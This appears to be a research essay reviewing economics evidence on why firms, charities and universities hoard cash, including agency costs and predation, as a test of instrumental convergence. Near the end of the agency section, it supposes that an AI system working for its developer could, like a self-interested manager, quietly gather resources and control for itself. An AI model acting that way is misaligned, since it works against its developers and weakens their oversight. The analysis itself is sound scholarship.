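A data centre can switch from training a language model to running a shop's website far more easily than a steelworks can switch to another product. Its owner can also rent out its computing power to other companies, as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet do. Alphabet's revenue from this business was 103% higher than a year earlier.

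However, computing capacity is much harder than cash to exchange for other things. A company can't pay wages in computing time, and renting out a data centre recovers its cost only over several years. Chips also lose value as better ones appear. A company that buys data centres is therefore exchanging a very flexible resource for a moderately flexible one with a higher expected return.

Computing power is also a poor hedge against bad years for the companies buying most of it. If demand for AI fell sharply, Amazon and Alphabet would earn less from their data centres just when other companies were trying to rent out or sell theirs. Computing power would therefore lose value when these companies most needed a reserve, while cash would keep its value.

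## Managers, owners and the agency costs of free cash flow

Managers at both Berkshire, which kept its cash, and Amazon, which spent it, were deciding what to do with shareholders' money. Managers may want to keep or spend more than shareholders would choose. *Corporate Governance and the Value of Cash Holdings* (Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith, 2005) traces this concern to Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that "negligence and profusion" must always prevail in companies whose owners leave others to run them. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defined agency costs as the losses to owners when managers act in their own interests, plus the cost of preventing those losses.

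Opler and colleagues found that firms with more than enough cash kept saving, but they could not show that conflict between managers and owners was the reason. Other economists have looked for evidence of this conflict in what managers do with surplus cash and how closely owners monitor them.

### Why managers gain from keeping cash

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that managers lose power whenever they pay money out, even if the payout is best for shareholders, because they control fewer resources afterwards. A payout also makes the firm more likely to need to raise money later, and investors look closely at a firm, its managers and their plans before they provide any.

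A manager who pays for projects with the firm's own cash avoids this inspection, as well as the risk that outside money will be expensive or unavailable. We therefore can't tell from the size of a firm's cash balance whether its managers meant to guard against a shortage or to avoid scrutiny.

Managers also gain from making the firm bigger than it should be. Their pay tends to rise with sales. Many firms reward middle managers with promotions instead of yearly bonuses, so they have to keep growing to create new posts. The conflict is worst in firms with a lot of free cash flow in Jensen's sense, because they have already funded every worthwhile project. Competition usually punishes firms that waste money, but Jensen pointed out that it is often weak in the activities that produce large surpluses.

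Jensen cites a 1984 study of 12 large American companies by Gordon Donaldson, who concluded that their managers were trying to maximise "corporate wealth" rather than the value of the firm. Donaldson described corporate wealth as the "cash, credit, and other corporate purchasing power" under the managers' command. That is close to a definition of flexible resources, though 12 companies are too few to show that most managers behave this way.

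### A manager who owns 5% of the firm

In the illustration of the firm with 100 to spare, the managers acted for the owners, who wanted the firm to keep 40 and pay out 60. Suppose instead that a single manager decides, and that she owns 5% of the firm. Holding a unit of cash until next year costs the owners together 0.02, of which she bears only 0.001. The first 40 units also save the owners an average of 0.125 each in outside finance, so she agrees with them that the firm should keep those. The other 60 save nothing, but she will keep them too if controlling a unit is worth more than 0.001 to her.

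If keeping each extra unit is worth 0.002 to her, perhaps because it makes her job safer, keeping all 60 gives her a benefit of 0.12 and costs her 0.06. The other owners lose 1.14, which is 19 times her net gain. She would pay out the 60 only if she owned more than 10% of the firm. This all-or-nothing result depends on each extra unit being worth the same to her. If the benefit shrank as the balance grew, she might keep a balance between 40 and 100.

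The manager could also spend the surplus. Suppose she pays 60 for a business that is worth only 54 to the owners. They lose 6, and her share of the loss is 0.3, or 0.005 per unit spent. Keeping the cash would give her a net benefit of 0.001 per unit, so she will prefer the purchase if running a larger firm is worth more than 0.006 per unit to her. The purchase costs the owners five times as much as hoarding, but it leaves the firm with the 40 in cash that they wanted.

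### How debt and takeovers force cash out

Managers can promise to pay out future cash by raising the dividend, but they can cut it later. Jensen argued that borrowing money to buy back shares is a much stronger promise, because lenders can take the firm to bankruptcy court if it misses a payment. If the firm in the illustration owed its lenders 60 this year, its manager could keep only 40.

Too much debt can cost the owners more than letting the manager keep all the cash. If the firm owed 80, it could keep only 20, and its expected costs would be 2.9, compared with 2.0 if the manager kept all 100. Jensen accepted that firms should stop adding debt once the extra cost, including the risk of bankruptcy, outweighs the extra discipline. He also thought that debt would help less in fast-growing firms, which have no free cash flow and must regularly raise money from investors anyway.

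A takeover can force a firm to pay out cash when its managers refuse to. A buyer who thinks the managers are wasting money can buy the firm, replace them and cut the spending. If the buyer borrowed to buy the firm, the new managers have to pay the lenders. Jensen also considered takeovers a symptom of the problem, because managers can spend surplus cash on buying other companies. But he thought a bad acquisition might waste less than a bad project, because a buyer that pays cash passes the money on to the other firm's shareholders.

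Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude oil prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and in 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion. However, people were using less oil and the industry needed to shrink. Its managers kept exploring, although Jensen cites estimates that each dollar they spent added at most 90 cents of value, and some of the estimates were below 60 cents. They also bought businesses they knew little about, such as a retailer (Mobil) and a maker of office equipment (Exxon). Oil companies' share prices tended to fall when they announced more exploration, whereas other industrial firms' share prices tended to rise when they announced more investment.

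Takeovers and takeover threats then forced the industry to cut back. Shareholders gained more than $17 billion from three large mergers. Phillips and Unocal restructured under threat of takeover, and Arco did so voluntarily. These three companies bought back 25% to 53% of their shares and cut their capital spending. Their shareholders gained 20% to 35% of the firms' market value.

Jensen's evidence from share prices in other industries is harder to interpret. Prices generally rose when firms replaced shares with debt, by as much as 21.9% in two days, and fell when firms did the reverse. His theory predicts this, but so does Myers and Majluf's, in which investors take a sale of shares as a sign that the shares are overpriced. The oil evidence is more specific, because it shows managers spending money at a loss. But it comes from one industry in an unusual decade, so it can't show how common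 the problem is.

### What firms did with legal windfalls

We could find out what managers do with a surplus by giving some firms money without changing their investment opportunities. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994), in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, came close to this experiment by studying lawsuits. From 110 companies that had won or lost awards, they selected 11 that had won cash for reasons that no longer affected their business, such as the infringement of a patent on a product they had stopped making. After taxes and legal fees, the median award was worth 22% of the firm's assets. Most of the firms had poor prospects. Their median Tobin's q, measured here as market value divided by the book value of assets, was 0.52, so investors valued the typical firm at about half of what its accounts showed.

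Managers who acted for shareholders would have paid out most of the money. Even under Myers and Majluf's theory, these firms had little reason to keep it, because they had few good projects to save for. The table shows what the firms did with it over roughly the next three years. The figures are separate medians, so they don't add up to 100%.

| Use of the award | Median, as a share of the award |
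|---|---|
| Higher dividends | 0% |
| Extra investment in plant and equipment | 6% |
| Extra purchases of the firm's own shares | 15% |
| Extra cash pay for the top three executives | 16% |
| Acquisitions of other businesses | 101% |

The typical firm also increased its long-term debt, by 15% of the award. This is the opposite of the borrowing that Jensen recommended, since these firms already had money they didn't need. The most troubled firms bought businesses in unfamiliar industries. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a credit collection business. It sold two of its three new businesses within two years.

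Managers also used the cash to protect their own positions. When the firms bought back shares, they mostly bought them from large outside shareholders who could have challenged the managers. Berkey Photo's largest shareholder, Nimslo, was planning to raise its stake to 45% until Berkey bought it out for more than the market price. UNC bought out a shareholder with a 20% stake, and in return the shareholder promised to leave the company alone for ten years.

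Three of the firms made no significant acquisitions, and other companies acquired all three within three years. A fourth, Howell, also made none but remained independent. Its chief executive had raised his own stake from 30% to 53%, so nobody could take the company over without his consent. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that cash makes a firm attractive to buyers, some of whom will waste the money themselves. A manager who wants to keep the firm independent may therefore have to waste it first. If so, takeovers don't always discipline managers as Jensen hoped, because the threat of a takeover can also make them spend faster.

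Eleven firms, most of them struggling, can't show what a typical firm would do. Some of the spending was also unavoidable or sensible. UNC, for example, spent about 54% of its award cleaning up after its uranium and mining operations. It isn't clear how much value the firms destroyed. By one measure, the median firm was worth $31 million less after three years than it would have been if it had put its investment money into an account earning 10%, but by another measure the difference was almost zero. The evidence about motives is stronger, because it is hard to explain why managers acting for all shareholders would leave dividends unchanged, raise their own pay and buy out their most powerful critics.

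### Acquisitions by cash-rich firms

*Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions* (Harford, 1999) tested Jensen's theory on a much larger sample of 487 acquisitions between 1977 and 1993. Cash-rich firms were more likely than others to attempt acquisitions, and their targets were more likely to be in a different industry and less likely to attract other bidders. Judging by share prices, cash-rich bidders destroyed seven cents of value for every dollar of excess cash they held. Operating performance fell abnormally after these mergers, which suggests that investors were right to be sceptical.

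Lie and Liu (2018), in *Corporate Cash Holdings and Acquisitions*, repeated the test on 2,785 acquisitions from 1985 to 2015. They also found that the more cash a buyer had, the worse its share price did when it announced a purchase. The relationship was strong when the buyer paid with its own shares, but there was no clear relationship when it paid with cash.

This fits poorly with the free cash flow theory, which is mainly about managers who spend surplus cash. Lie and Liu argue that investors were reacting to the choice of payment. A buyer that pays with shares when it has plenty of cash seems to think its shares are overpriced, so investors mark them down. Lie and Liu found that firms with more cash were no more likely to make acquisitions, and that operating performance improved more after a purchase when the buyer had held more cash.

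Share prices are therefore much weaker evidence of waste than they seemed in 1999. The two studies measure cash slightly differently, which could explain part of their disagreement about how often cash-rich firms buy other companies. Many companies hold cash for good reasons, so a test that compares all cash-rich firms with all others could easily miss a minority that waste it.

### Oversight and the amount kept

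If managers like to hoard cash, firms with weaker oversight should hold more of it. Dittmar, Mahrt-Smith and Servaes (2003) found that firms hold more cash in countries that protect shareholders poorly. Ammann, Oesch and Schmid (2010) compared individual firms, scoring more than 1,600 of them from 46 countries on 64 features of corporate governance (the rules and institutions through which owners control managers). Firms with poor governance held significantly more cash.

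American firms show the opposite pattern. Harford, Mansi and Maxwell (2008), in *Corporate governance and firm cash holdings in the US*, measured governance by insider ownership and by takeover defences, which are rules that make it harder to buy a company against its managers' wishes. Firms with weaker governance had smaller cash reserves. Those with excess cash and few shareholder rights spent more on acquisitions and capital projects and were less profitable. When they returned money to shareholders, they preferred buying back shares to raising dividends. This fits Jensen's argument about promises, because a share buyback, unlike a higher dividend, doesn't commit managers to future payments.

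Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith followed American firms with excess cash for five years. In that time, the median firm used up almost 30% of the excess. Firms with many takeover defences used up more than half, while firms with few kept theirs. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith found a similar but smaller difference when they measured oversight by the size of large investors' stakes.

Gao, Harford and Li (2013), in *Determinants of corporate cash policy*, compared listed American firms with private ones and found that the private firms held about half as much cash. The precautionary motive predicts the opposite, because private firms find it harder to raise money. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to much higher agency costs in listed firms. A private firm often has an owner who runs it or watches it closely, and who bears most of the cost of idle money, unlike a manager with a 5% stake. The comparison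 is imperfect because the two groups differ in other ways. For example, Graham and Leary found that many young companies list with very large cash balances.

These results can all be true because a firm's cash balance depends on both how much of the surplus managers withhold from owners and how much of that they then spend. Weak oversight lets managers withhold more, but the balance rises only if they don't spend it. If the manager in the illustration spent 80 on a bad acquisition, the firm would have 20 in cash, less than a well-run firm with the same surplus, and she would wrongly appear to be the less greedy manager.

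Whether managers hoard or spend cash may depend on how safe it is for them to hold it. In the United States, a large balance can attract a hostile buyer or an investor like Kerkorian at Chrysler. Where shareholders have few rights, managers can keep the money with less fear of being challenged. This would explain why firms with weak oversight hold more cash in most countries but less in the United States, though none of these studies tests the explanation directly. Listed American firms could still hold more than private ones, because their managers may aim for a higher balance. Poorly supervised managers would then spend any cash above that target more quickly.

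### What investors pay for a dollar inside the firm

Investors should discount a company's cash if they expect managers to waste it. Faulkender and Wang (2006), in *Corporate Financial Policy and the Value of Cash*, estimated this discount by comparing each firm's share return over a year with the change in its cash, controlling for changes in profits, investment, debt and other factors. They found that an extra dollar of cash added about 94 cents to the market value of the average firm's shares. It added less if the firm already had a lot of cash or debt, or could raise money easily. The precautionary models also predict that cash is worth less to firms with large reserves or easy access to finance, so a value below a dollar doesn't by itself show that managers are misusing the money.

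Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith used the same method to compare the best-governed third of American firms with the worst-governed third. In the version of their paper published in 2007, investors valued a dollar of cash at 42 to 88 cents in a poorly governed firm, depending on the measure of governance, and at $1.27 to $1.62 in a well-governed one.

Those last figures are too high to be plausible. Halford, McConnell and colleagues (2020) point out in *Existing Methods Provide Unreliable Estimates of the Marginal Value of Cash* that a dollar inside the firm can't be worth more than it would cost to raise another one. If raising money costs a proportion t of the sum raised, the firm has to raise 1/(1 − t) dollars to receive one. A cost of 8%, which is at the upper end of average costs for share sales by listed firms, gives a limit of $1.09, and even a cost of 25% gives only $1.33. For a dollar to be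 worth $1.62, an average, well-governed firm would have to lose 38% of whatever it raises.

Halford and colleagues also tested whether the method gives the same answer when cash rises and when it falls, as it should if it measures what a dollar is worth. For the average firm, the estimated value of a dollar was $1.07 in years when cash rose and 15 cents in years when it fell. For firms whose cash rose one year and fell the next, the estimate was seven times as high in the first year as in the second, but a dollar is unlikely to lose most of its value to the same firm within a year.

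Dasgupta, Li and Li (2022), in *The Marginal Value of Cash*, explain what may be going wrong. All the money that comes into a firm has to go somewhere:

cash flow + new outside finance = change in other assets + change in cash + dividends

The method holds new finance, other assets and dividends fixed, so cash can rise by a dollar only if cash flow rises by a dollar. But high cash flow is also good news about future years, which leads investors to raise the share price further. The method therefore measures what investors will pay for a firm that has just earned another dollar, rather than what they would pay for the dollar alone.

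Dasgupta and colleagues estimated the value of cash differently, using a model in which a manager decides how much the firm invests and saves, and can divert part of its cash and income to private use. They chose the model's parameters so that simulated firms resembled real ones. On average, an extra dollar of cash was worth about $1.018 before subtracting the roughly 1.3 cents that managers take, and $1.005 to shareholders afterwards. The value to shareholders is very close to the $1.006 in Bolton and colleagues' model, which had no self-interested managers.

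An average loss of a cent or so per dollar suggests that most firms look after their cash reasonably well. However, the figure depends on the model's assumptions. When a simulated firm is paying money out or raising it, each dollar of its cash must be worth close to a dollar unless managers benefit a great deal from each dollar they keep. The figure is also an average, so it doesn't rule out severe waste in particular firms.

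Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith also tested whether oversight matters without using the disputed method. They compared firms' market values with the book value of their assets, and found that excess cash added roughly twice as much value in well-governed firms as in poorly governed ones. After firms drew down their excess cash, returns on assets fell in those with poor oversight but not in those with good governance. These results are good evidence that weak oversight makes cash less valuable to owners, but we don't have a reliable figure for how much less.

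A large cash balance is not in itself a sign of hoarding. Dasgupta and colleagues estimated that an extra dollar was worth more to shareholders in firms that already held a lot of cash. Economists at the Kansas City Fed concluded that American firms were not hoarding at the end of 2023, because cash ratios were higher in firms with better investment opportunities and higher profits. But they didn't examine oversight, and Jensen expected managers to have the most money to waste in highly profitable firms.

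### Risky investments and private benefits

Some of what accountants call cash would also be a poor reserve. *What determines the composition of a firm's total cash reserves?* notes that American firms have had to report the fair value of their financial assets since 2009. In a 2017 paper, Ran Duchin and three co-authors used these reports to show that firms' holdings include risky securities. *The Savings of Corporate Giants*, by Darmouni and Mota, found that the largest non-financial firms' bond portfolios grew over a decade until they were at least as large as their cash-like holdings, mainly because the firms bought more corporate bonds.

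Corporate bonds can fall in value and become hard to sell in a crisis, which is when a firm might need its reserve. This suggests that the largest firms are not holding all of this money as a precaution. Managers may be investing it instead of returning it to shareholders, who could buy the same bonds themselves. A more innocent explanation is that these firms can borrow so easily that they don't need a safe reserve, so they prefer to earn a higher return on money that taxes discouraged them from paying out.

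Nikolov and Whited (2014), in *Agency Conflicts and Cash*, tried to find out which of managers' interests affects cash most. Their model, on which Dasgupta and colleagues based theirs, includes three:

- **Low ownership.** A manager who owns little of the firm bears little of the cost of idle cash, as in the illustration.
- **Pay linked to size.** Some managers earn more when the firm is larger, whether or not it is worth more.
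- **Private benefits.** Managers can divert some of the firm's resources to their own use, for example through perquisites such as company jets.

Managers' private benefits had a critical effect on cash policy, while pay linked to firm size mattered less. Managers took more private benefits in firms where large shareholders and institutions owned less of the stock, which is further evidence that oversight restrains them. Managers' own low shareholdings helped explain the long-run rise in cash, but conflicts between managers and shareholders did little to explain why small firms hold so much of it. This fits the evidence that small firms save because outside funding is expensive for them, and suggests that managers' interests matter mainly in larger firms, which have less need of a reserve.

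### Managers as agents with goals of their own

The most useful feature of this evidence for instrumental convergence is that managers' personal goals differ from the firm's. Firms broadly share one final goal, but their managers may want security, status, higher pay or a larger organisation to run, and control over the firm's money helps with all of these. We can reasonably infer that this is a small case of convergence across goals. The inference is limited because economists deduce managers' goals from their behaviour instead of observing them, and managers who want different things may still share a strong interest in keeping their jobs.

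Some of a firm's accumulation therefore serves the people who make its decisions rather than the firm's stated goal. The same could be true of any agent that handles resources for someone else, including an AI system working for its developer. The owners' target no longer limits such an agent, because it weighs its own benefit against the small share of the losses it bears. Its behaviour also may not look like accumulation. The firms in Blanchard and colleagues' study spent their windfalls on oil wells and on removing a rival shareholder, which left the firms with less cash and their managers with more control.

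## Cash as protection against rivals, and whether competition selects for saving

In models of precautionary saving, a firm's bad years come from chance. A rival can also cause them deliberately through predatory pricing, which means selling below cost until the firm closes and then raising prices again. Cash protects a firm against this, but the amount it needs depends on how much the rival can afford to lose.

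### How a rival can cut off a firm's funding

The simplest account of predatory pricing is that the firm with more money outlasts the other. In 1958 the economist John McGee argued that this strategy would be irrational, because the large firm sells more and so loses more from a price cut, and because investors should be willing to fund an efficient small firm until the price war ends. Bolton, Brodley and Riordan, in *Predatory Pricing*, accept that the simple account fails if the small firm can always find investors.

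Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, explained why a firm under attack by a rival may not find investors willing to fund it. Investors worry that managers will misuse their money, so they threaten to stop funding a firm that performs poorly. This threat motivates managers, but it also gives rivals a reason to make the firm perform poorly. In *Agency Problems, Financial Contracting, and Predation*, a working-paper version, predation can work even when everyone knows that the firm is worth funding.

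Suppose an established firm would gain 50 if a new competitor closed. By spending 20 on price cuts, it can raise the chance that the competitor has a bad first year from 30% to 80%. If the competitor's bank always withdraws its loan after a bad year, the price cuts raise the chance of closure by 50 percentage points. That is worth 25, more than the cuts cost, so the firm makes them. If the bank renewed the loan after 30% of bad years, the cuts would be worth only 17.5, less than they cost, and the firm would not make them.

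But a more forgiving bank has less control over the manager, so Bolton and Scharfstein's best contract balances the two dangers. The bank can't simply promise to forgive losses caused by a price war. As Bolton, Brodley and Riordan point out, it may be unable to tell a price war from bad management, and proving the difference in court would be expensive and uncertain. A large enough cash reserve would make the price cuts pointless, and the firm holding it might never have to spend it. But the manager would have less to fear from the bank, which brings back the conflict between managers and investors.

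Bolton, Brodley and Riordan apply the theory to cable television in Sacramento, California. A new company raised $6 million and laid cables past 5,000 homes, in a market of 400,000. It needed to sign up 25% to 30% of those 5,000 homes to break even. The existing monopoly spent about $1 million on drastic price cuts, and the newcomer signed up only 170 homes, or 3.4%. It stopped connecting customers after eight months and lost nearly $5 million that it could not recover. In an internal memo, the monopoly discussed sending a message to the newcomer's bankers.

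The newcomer's main owners were rich and had arranged a line of credit, but they never drew on it because they didn't want to risk more of their own wealth. A credit line is therefore a weaker defence than cash if the people behind it can become unwilling to use it. The two sides settled during the trial for $12 million, so no court decided whether the price cuts caused the failure.

Economists disagree about how often predatory pricing happens. Roland Koller examined 23 American court cases and found that firms had attempted it in seven and succeeded in four. Zerbe and Cooper, who looked at a partly overlapping set of 40 cases, found it in 27. Neither count includes disputes that never reached a court.

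### When the useful amount depends on what others hold

Suppose a price war costs a small firm 5 a month and its larger rival 10, and neither can raise money once the war starts. If the rival has 60 in cash, it can fight for six months, so the small firm needs slightly more than 30 to outlast it. If the rival's reserve grows to 100, the small firm needs more than 50, even though its own business has not changed.

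This changes the value of an extra unit of cash. When a firm saves to protect itself against chance events, each extra unit usually helps less than the one before. But in a price war, a reserve of 29 only delays a closure that a reserve of 31 would prevent. The few units that take the firm past its rival's limit can be worth more than all the others combined.

If both firms double their reserves, neither is safer and both pay twice as much to hold them. Rivalry can therefore raise the amount of cash each firm aims to hold, and by inference the same would apply to the resources of AI agents that compete with one another. The cost of holding cash still sets a limit. If staying in the market is worth 3 a year to the small firm and holding cash costs 2% a year, the firm should never hold more than 150, which costs 3 a year to hold.

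### Do firms save because of their rivals?

Rivals threaten a firm most when they want the same opportunities, because they can take any that it can't afford. Haushalter, Klasa and Maxwell (2007), in *The influence of product market dynamics on a firm's cash holdings*, found that firms held more cash and used more derivatives if their investment opportunities were more closely tied to those of their rivals. This was true both between and within industries. According to Sun and colleagues (2021), the evidence on derivatives comes from large American manufacturers between 1993 and 1997. Among those firms, the ones that used more derivatives held less cash, as we would expect if each can replace the other.

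The link between shared opportunities and cash has another possible explanation. Firms with similar prospects tend to have bad years together, when banks are under strain and few buyers want the industry's equipment, so they would need more cash even if no rival tried to harm them.

Hoberg, Phillips and Prabhala (2014), in *Product Market Threats, Payouts, and Financial Flexibility*, measured threats from rivals using the words in companies' descriptions of their products. Their measure, product market fluidity, is high when rivals' products are becoming more like the firm's own. A maker of heart monitors would score highly if many other companies had just begun to describe heart monitors. Firms with higher fluidity were less likely to pay dividends or buy back shares, and held more cash. The effect on cash was stronger for firms with less access to financial markets.

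That last result fits the precautionary motive well. But firms in markets where products change quickly also have riskier income and more new opportunities, and both would be reasons to save even without a threat from rivals.

### Do cash-rich firms take customers from others?

Frésard (2010), in *Financial Strength and Product Market Behavior*, tested whether cash helps firms gain market share. Success also produces cash, so Frésard used only the differences in cash that could be predicted from asset tangibility, the share of a firm's assets that are physical. Firms with fewer physical assets tend to hold more cash.

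Frésard found that, across 105 product markets, when a firm's cash relative to its rivals' rose by one standard deviation, its market share grew by 2.9% over the next two years. A firm with 10% of its market would reach about 10.3%. The gain was larger when rivals were financially weak. Firms with large reserves also became more valuable and more profitable than their cash-poor rivals.

This method works only if tangibility has no other effect on market share, which is doubtful. A firm with few physical assets may own good software or patents and win customers because its products are better.

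Frésard's other test used large cuts in American import tariffs, which exposed firms to foreign competitors. Firms with more cash gained market share relative to the others. This is better evidence that cash caused the gains because the firms had their cash before the shock, as in Duchin and colleagues' study of the 2007 crisis. The evidence would be weaker if well-run firms had expected the cuts and saved in advance.

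Frésard's thesis, *Three Essays on Corporate Cash Holdings* (2009), contains an earlier version of the study with more detail on how cash helps. Cash-rich firms gained market share by spending on equipment, research and staff, but there was no sign that advertising or acquisitions helped. Cash also seemed to discourage rivals before anyone spent it. When the firms already in a market had one standard deviation more cash, about 5% fewer new competitors entered. Firms with cash-rich rivals also invested less than their opportunities seemed to justify.

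The estimates changed between versions. The thesis puts the gain in market share at 1.8% instead of 2.9%. It also reports that cash mattered twice as much in concentrated markets, where a few firms make most of the sales. Frésard's summary of the later paper reports that cash mattered twice as much in competitive markets. The evidence that cash helps is fairly good, but it is unclear in which kind of market it helps most.

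Tariff cuts can also show whether firms save more when competition increases. Frésard and Valta (2013), in *Competitive Pressure and Corporate Investment*, found that American firms responded to large tariff cuts by building up cash and spending less on equipment and research. But Adler, Ahn and Dao (2025), in *Tariffs, Corporate Cash Holdings, and Innovation*, studied large firms in the G7 economies and found no change in cash when a firm's own country lowered its tariffs. These firms saved more when other countries were about to lower their tariffs, and afterwards they spent more on research and filed more patents.

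The large firms that Adler and colleagues studied were therefore saving for an opportunity, and showed no sign of saving for protection. Large firms can usually raise money easily, so they may have less to fear from a price war. The results also show that firms can anticipate some tariff changes, which is a problem for any test that treats the changes as a surprise.

### How saving could spread without anyone choosing it

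If cash-rich firms take market share from others, they will make up more of the economy, whatever their reasons for holding cash. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that firms survive if they make profits, whether through careful planning or luck. They only have to do better than their actual competitors, not make the largest possible profit.

Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, the only travellers still moving are on that road. None of them knew where the petrol was, though an observer might call them wise. We can extend the example to reserves by supposing that the stations are far apart, in which case the drivers still moving would be those who happened to have large fuel tanks. With stations close together, a large tank would just be extra weight.

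Survival is also weak evidence of skill. Alchian cites an example by the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair up and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So we can't conclude that a large cash holding kept an old company alive without knowing how many similar companies failed.

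To see when selection would favour reserves, suppose there are many cautious firms and many bold ones, and each group starts with a total wealth of 100. The cautious firms keep reserves and grow by 3% every year. The bold firms keep none, grow by 10% in nine years out of ten and lose half their wealth in the other, so their growth averages 4% a year. The table shows each group's total wealth.

| Years | Cautious firms | Bold firms, if all have their bad years together | Bold firms, if their bad years come at different times |
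|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 134 | 118 | 148 |
| 50 | 438 | 228 | 711 |
| 100 | 1,922 | 519 | 5,050 |

If all the bold firms have their bad years together, the cautious firms own 79% of the wealth after a century despite their lower average growth, because a firm that loses half its wealth has to double what is left to recover. If the bold firms have their bad years at different times, they own most of the wealth instead. About two-thirds of them are poorer than a typical cautious firm, but the lucky third have grown enormously. Selection therefore favours reserves most clearly when bad years hit many firms at once, as in a credit crisis. Otherwise it can favour firms that took risks and were lucky, a possibility Alchian also recognised.

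### When savers come to own most of the wealth

In a 1992 paper, the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley worked out who ends up with the wealth in a market where traders save part of what they have and invest it in assets with uncertain payoffs. The winner is the trader whose wealth has the highest average compound growth. If everyone saves the same fraction, this is the trader who divides their money among the assets according to each asset's true probability of paying off. A trader who saves more can win with worse investments, and a rational trader with a different attitude to risk can lose almost everything.

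In a 2006 paper, Blume and Easley let traders choose how much to save and assumed complete markets, meaning that traders can buy a contract that pays out in any possible event. They also assumed that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. In the simplest case, where the same chances apply every year, each trader's long-run success depends on this number:

survival index = ln(β) − I

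Here β is the trader's discount factor, which is how much they value consumption next year relative to this year. A patient trader has a higher β and saves more. I measures the error in the trader's beliefs, and is zero if those beliefs are correct. The traders with the highest index end up with almost everything, and attitudes to risk no longer matter.

Suppose a fair coin decides which assets pay off each year. One trader has a discount factor of 0.97 and knows that the coin is fair, so the index is −0.030. Another has a discount factor of 0.98 but thinks that heads has a 55% chance. This error lowers the second trader's index by 0.005, to −0.025, so the patient but mistaken trader wins. If that trader put the chance of heads at 60%, the error would lower the index by 0.020 and the accurate trader would win. The process can be very slow. In the first case, if both traders have logarithmic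 utility, the patient trader's wealth takes about 130 years to double relative to the other's.

The result can fail when markets are incomplete. Traders who disagree may then have no contract that lets them bet on their disagreement, so those who are wrong don't lose money to those who are right. A mistake can even help a trader survive, for example by making them save more. Real firms also face risks that no contract covers, which suggests that some could survive because they are too cautious and hold more cash than their risks justify.

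However, the traders in these models save by consuming less, and their savings can go into any asset. A firm that puts all its profits into factories is saving as much as one that puts them in the bank, and will usually grow faster if it avoids a crisis. So competition in these models favours agents that accumulate wealth, but it would favour holding cash only if doing so prevented large enough losses. Money that a firm pays out isn't necessarily consumed either, because the firm's owners can invest it in another firm.

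Selection also makes it harder to test instrumental convergence with corporate cash. If cash-rich firms are common only because the others failed, their cash is evidence that reserves help firms survive, but not that firms pursue them. Alchian's theory predicts that the mix of firms will change even if no individual firm does. The rise in average cash after 1980 partly fits this, although it came from newly listed companies entering the market rather than from cash-rich firms outliving others. But financially constrained firms save more out of extra income when their hedging needs are high, and the American firms that Frésard and Valta studied built up cash after the tariffs protecting them fell. Selection among firms that never change can't explain these responses, so at least some of the saving is a choice.

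## Organisations with other goals: nonprofits, universities and governments

Firms broadly share one final goal, so organisations with other goals, such as hospices, universities and finance ministries, offer a closer test of instrumental convergence. If they also build up reserves for similar reasons, the profit motive can't be the whole explanation.

Nonprofits and governments also have no shareholders, whose claim on spare cash limits saving in the precautionary models. A nonprofit can make a surplus but can't pay it out to owners, so it must save each dollar or spend it on its work. It should save a dollar only if that dollar is likely to do more good later than now. But nobody outside the nonprofit can collect the surplus, so nobody has a strong financial reason to check whether its managers are saving too much.

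### Charities and their donors

Charities often put part of their donations into an endowment, a fund they invest to support future spending. Fisman and Hubbard (2005), in *Precautionary savings and the governance of nonprofit organizations*, modelled a charity that saves to keep its spending steady when its income falls. Managers can easily divert these savings to their own use, so donors must weigh steadier services against a greater risk that managers will take the money.

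Fisman and Hubbard tested the model on American nonprofits. In states with poor government oversight, managers' pay followed donations more closely, and charities put a smaller percentage of donations into their endowments. According to Core, Guay and Verdi's summary of the research, donors also limited their gifts and required charities to spend them. By contrast, companies with weak shareholder protection tend to hold more cash in most countries. A plausible reason is that donors can attach conditions before they give, while shareholders have to get money out of a firm that already has it.

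Fisman and Hubbard found in *The Role of Nonprofit Endowments* that many charities still had larger endowments than steady spending would normally justify. In *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms*, Core, Guay and Verdi (2006) considered three explanations: these charities might be preparing to grow, donors might trust them because they were well monitored, or their managers might be serving themselves. Most of the excess endowments persisted, and the charities that kept them did not expand their programmes or investments faster than others. The evidence didn't fit better monitoring either, so self-serving managers were the remaining explanation.

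*A Replication of "Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-profit Firms"* (Calabrese and Gupta, 2019) confirmed the result for programmes but found that charities with persistent excess endowments did add more fixed assets, such as buildings. Some may therefore have been saving for a purpose, although managers can also want larger buildings for their own enjoyment.

Charities' operating reserves look too small, if anything. *Do operating reserves stabilize spending by nonprofit organizations?* used data from 1995 to 2011 and found that these reserves reduced spending gaps in downturns only slightly. Managers seemed to value current spending more than saving, and the reserves were not associated with agency problems. Holding up to six months of spending in reserve, a common rule of thumb, would not be enough to keep all spending on its usual path in bad times.

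### Why universities have endowments

In 1988, Harvard's endowment was $4.2 billion and Yale's was $2.1 billion. Hansmann (1990), in *Why Do Universities Have Endowments?*, found problems with every reason he examined for holding such large funds.

The most common justification for endowments is fairness between generations. The economist James Tobin described trustees as guardians of the future who want to support the same activities for ever. Hansmann objected that future students will probably be richer than today's, so saving for them takes from the poorer generation to give to the richer. Saving could still be efficient, because endowments had earned about 4% a year after inflation while income per person grew by about 2%. But research and teaching are also investments in the future, and a university should compare their returns with those on shares and bonds.

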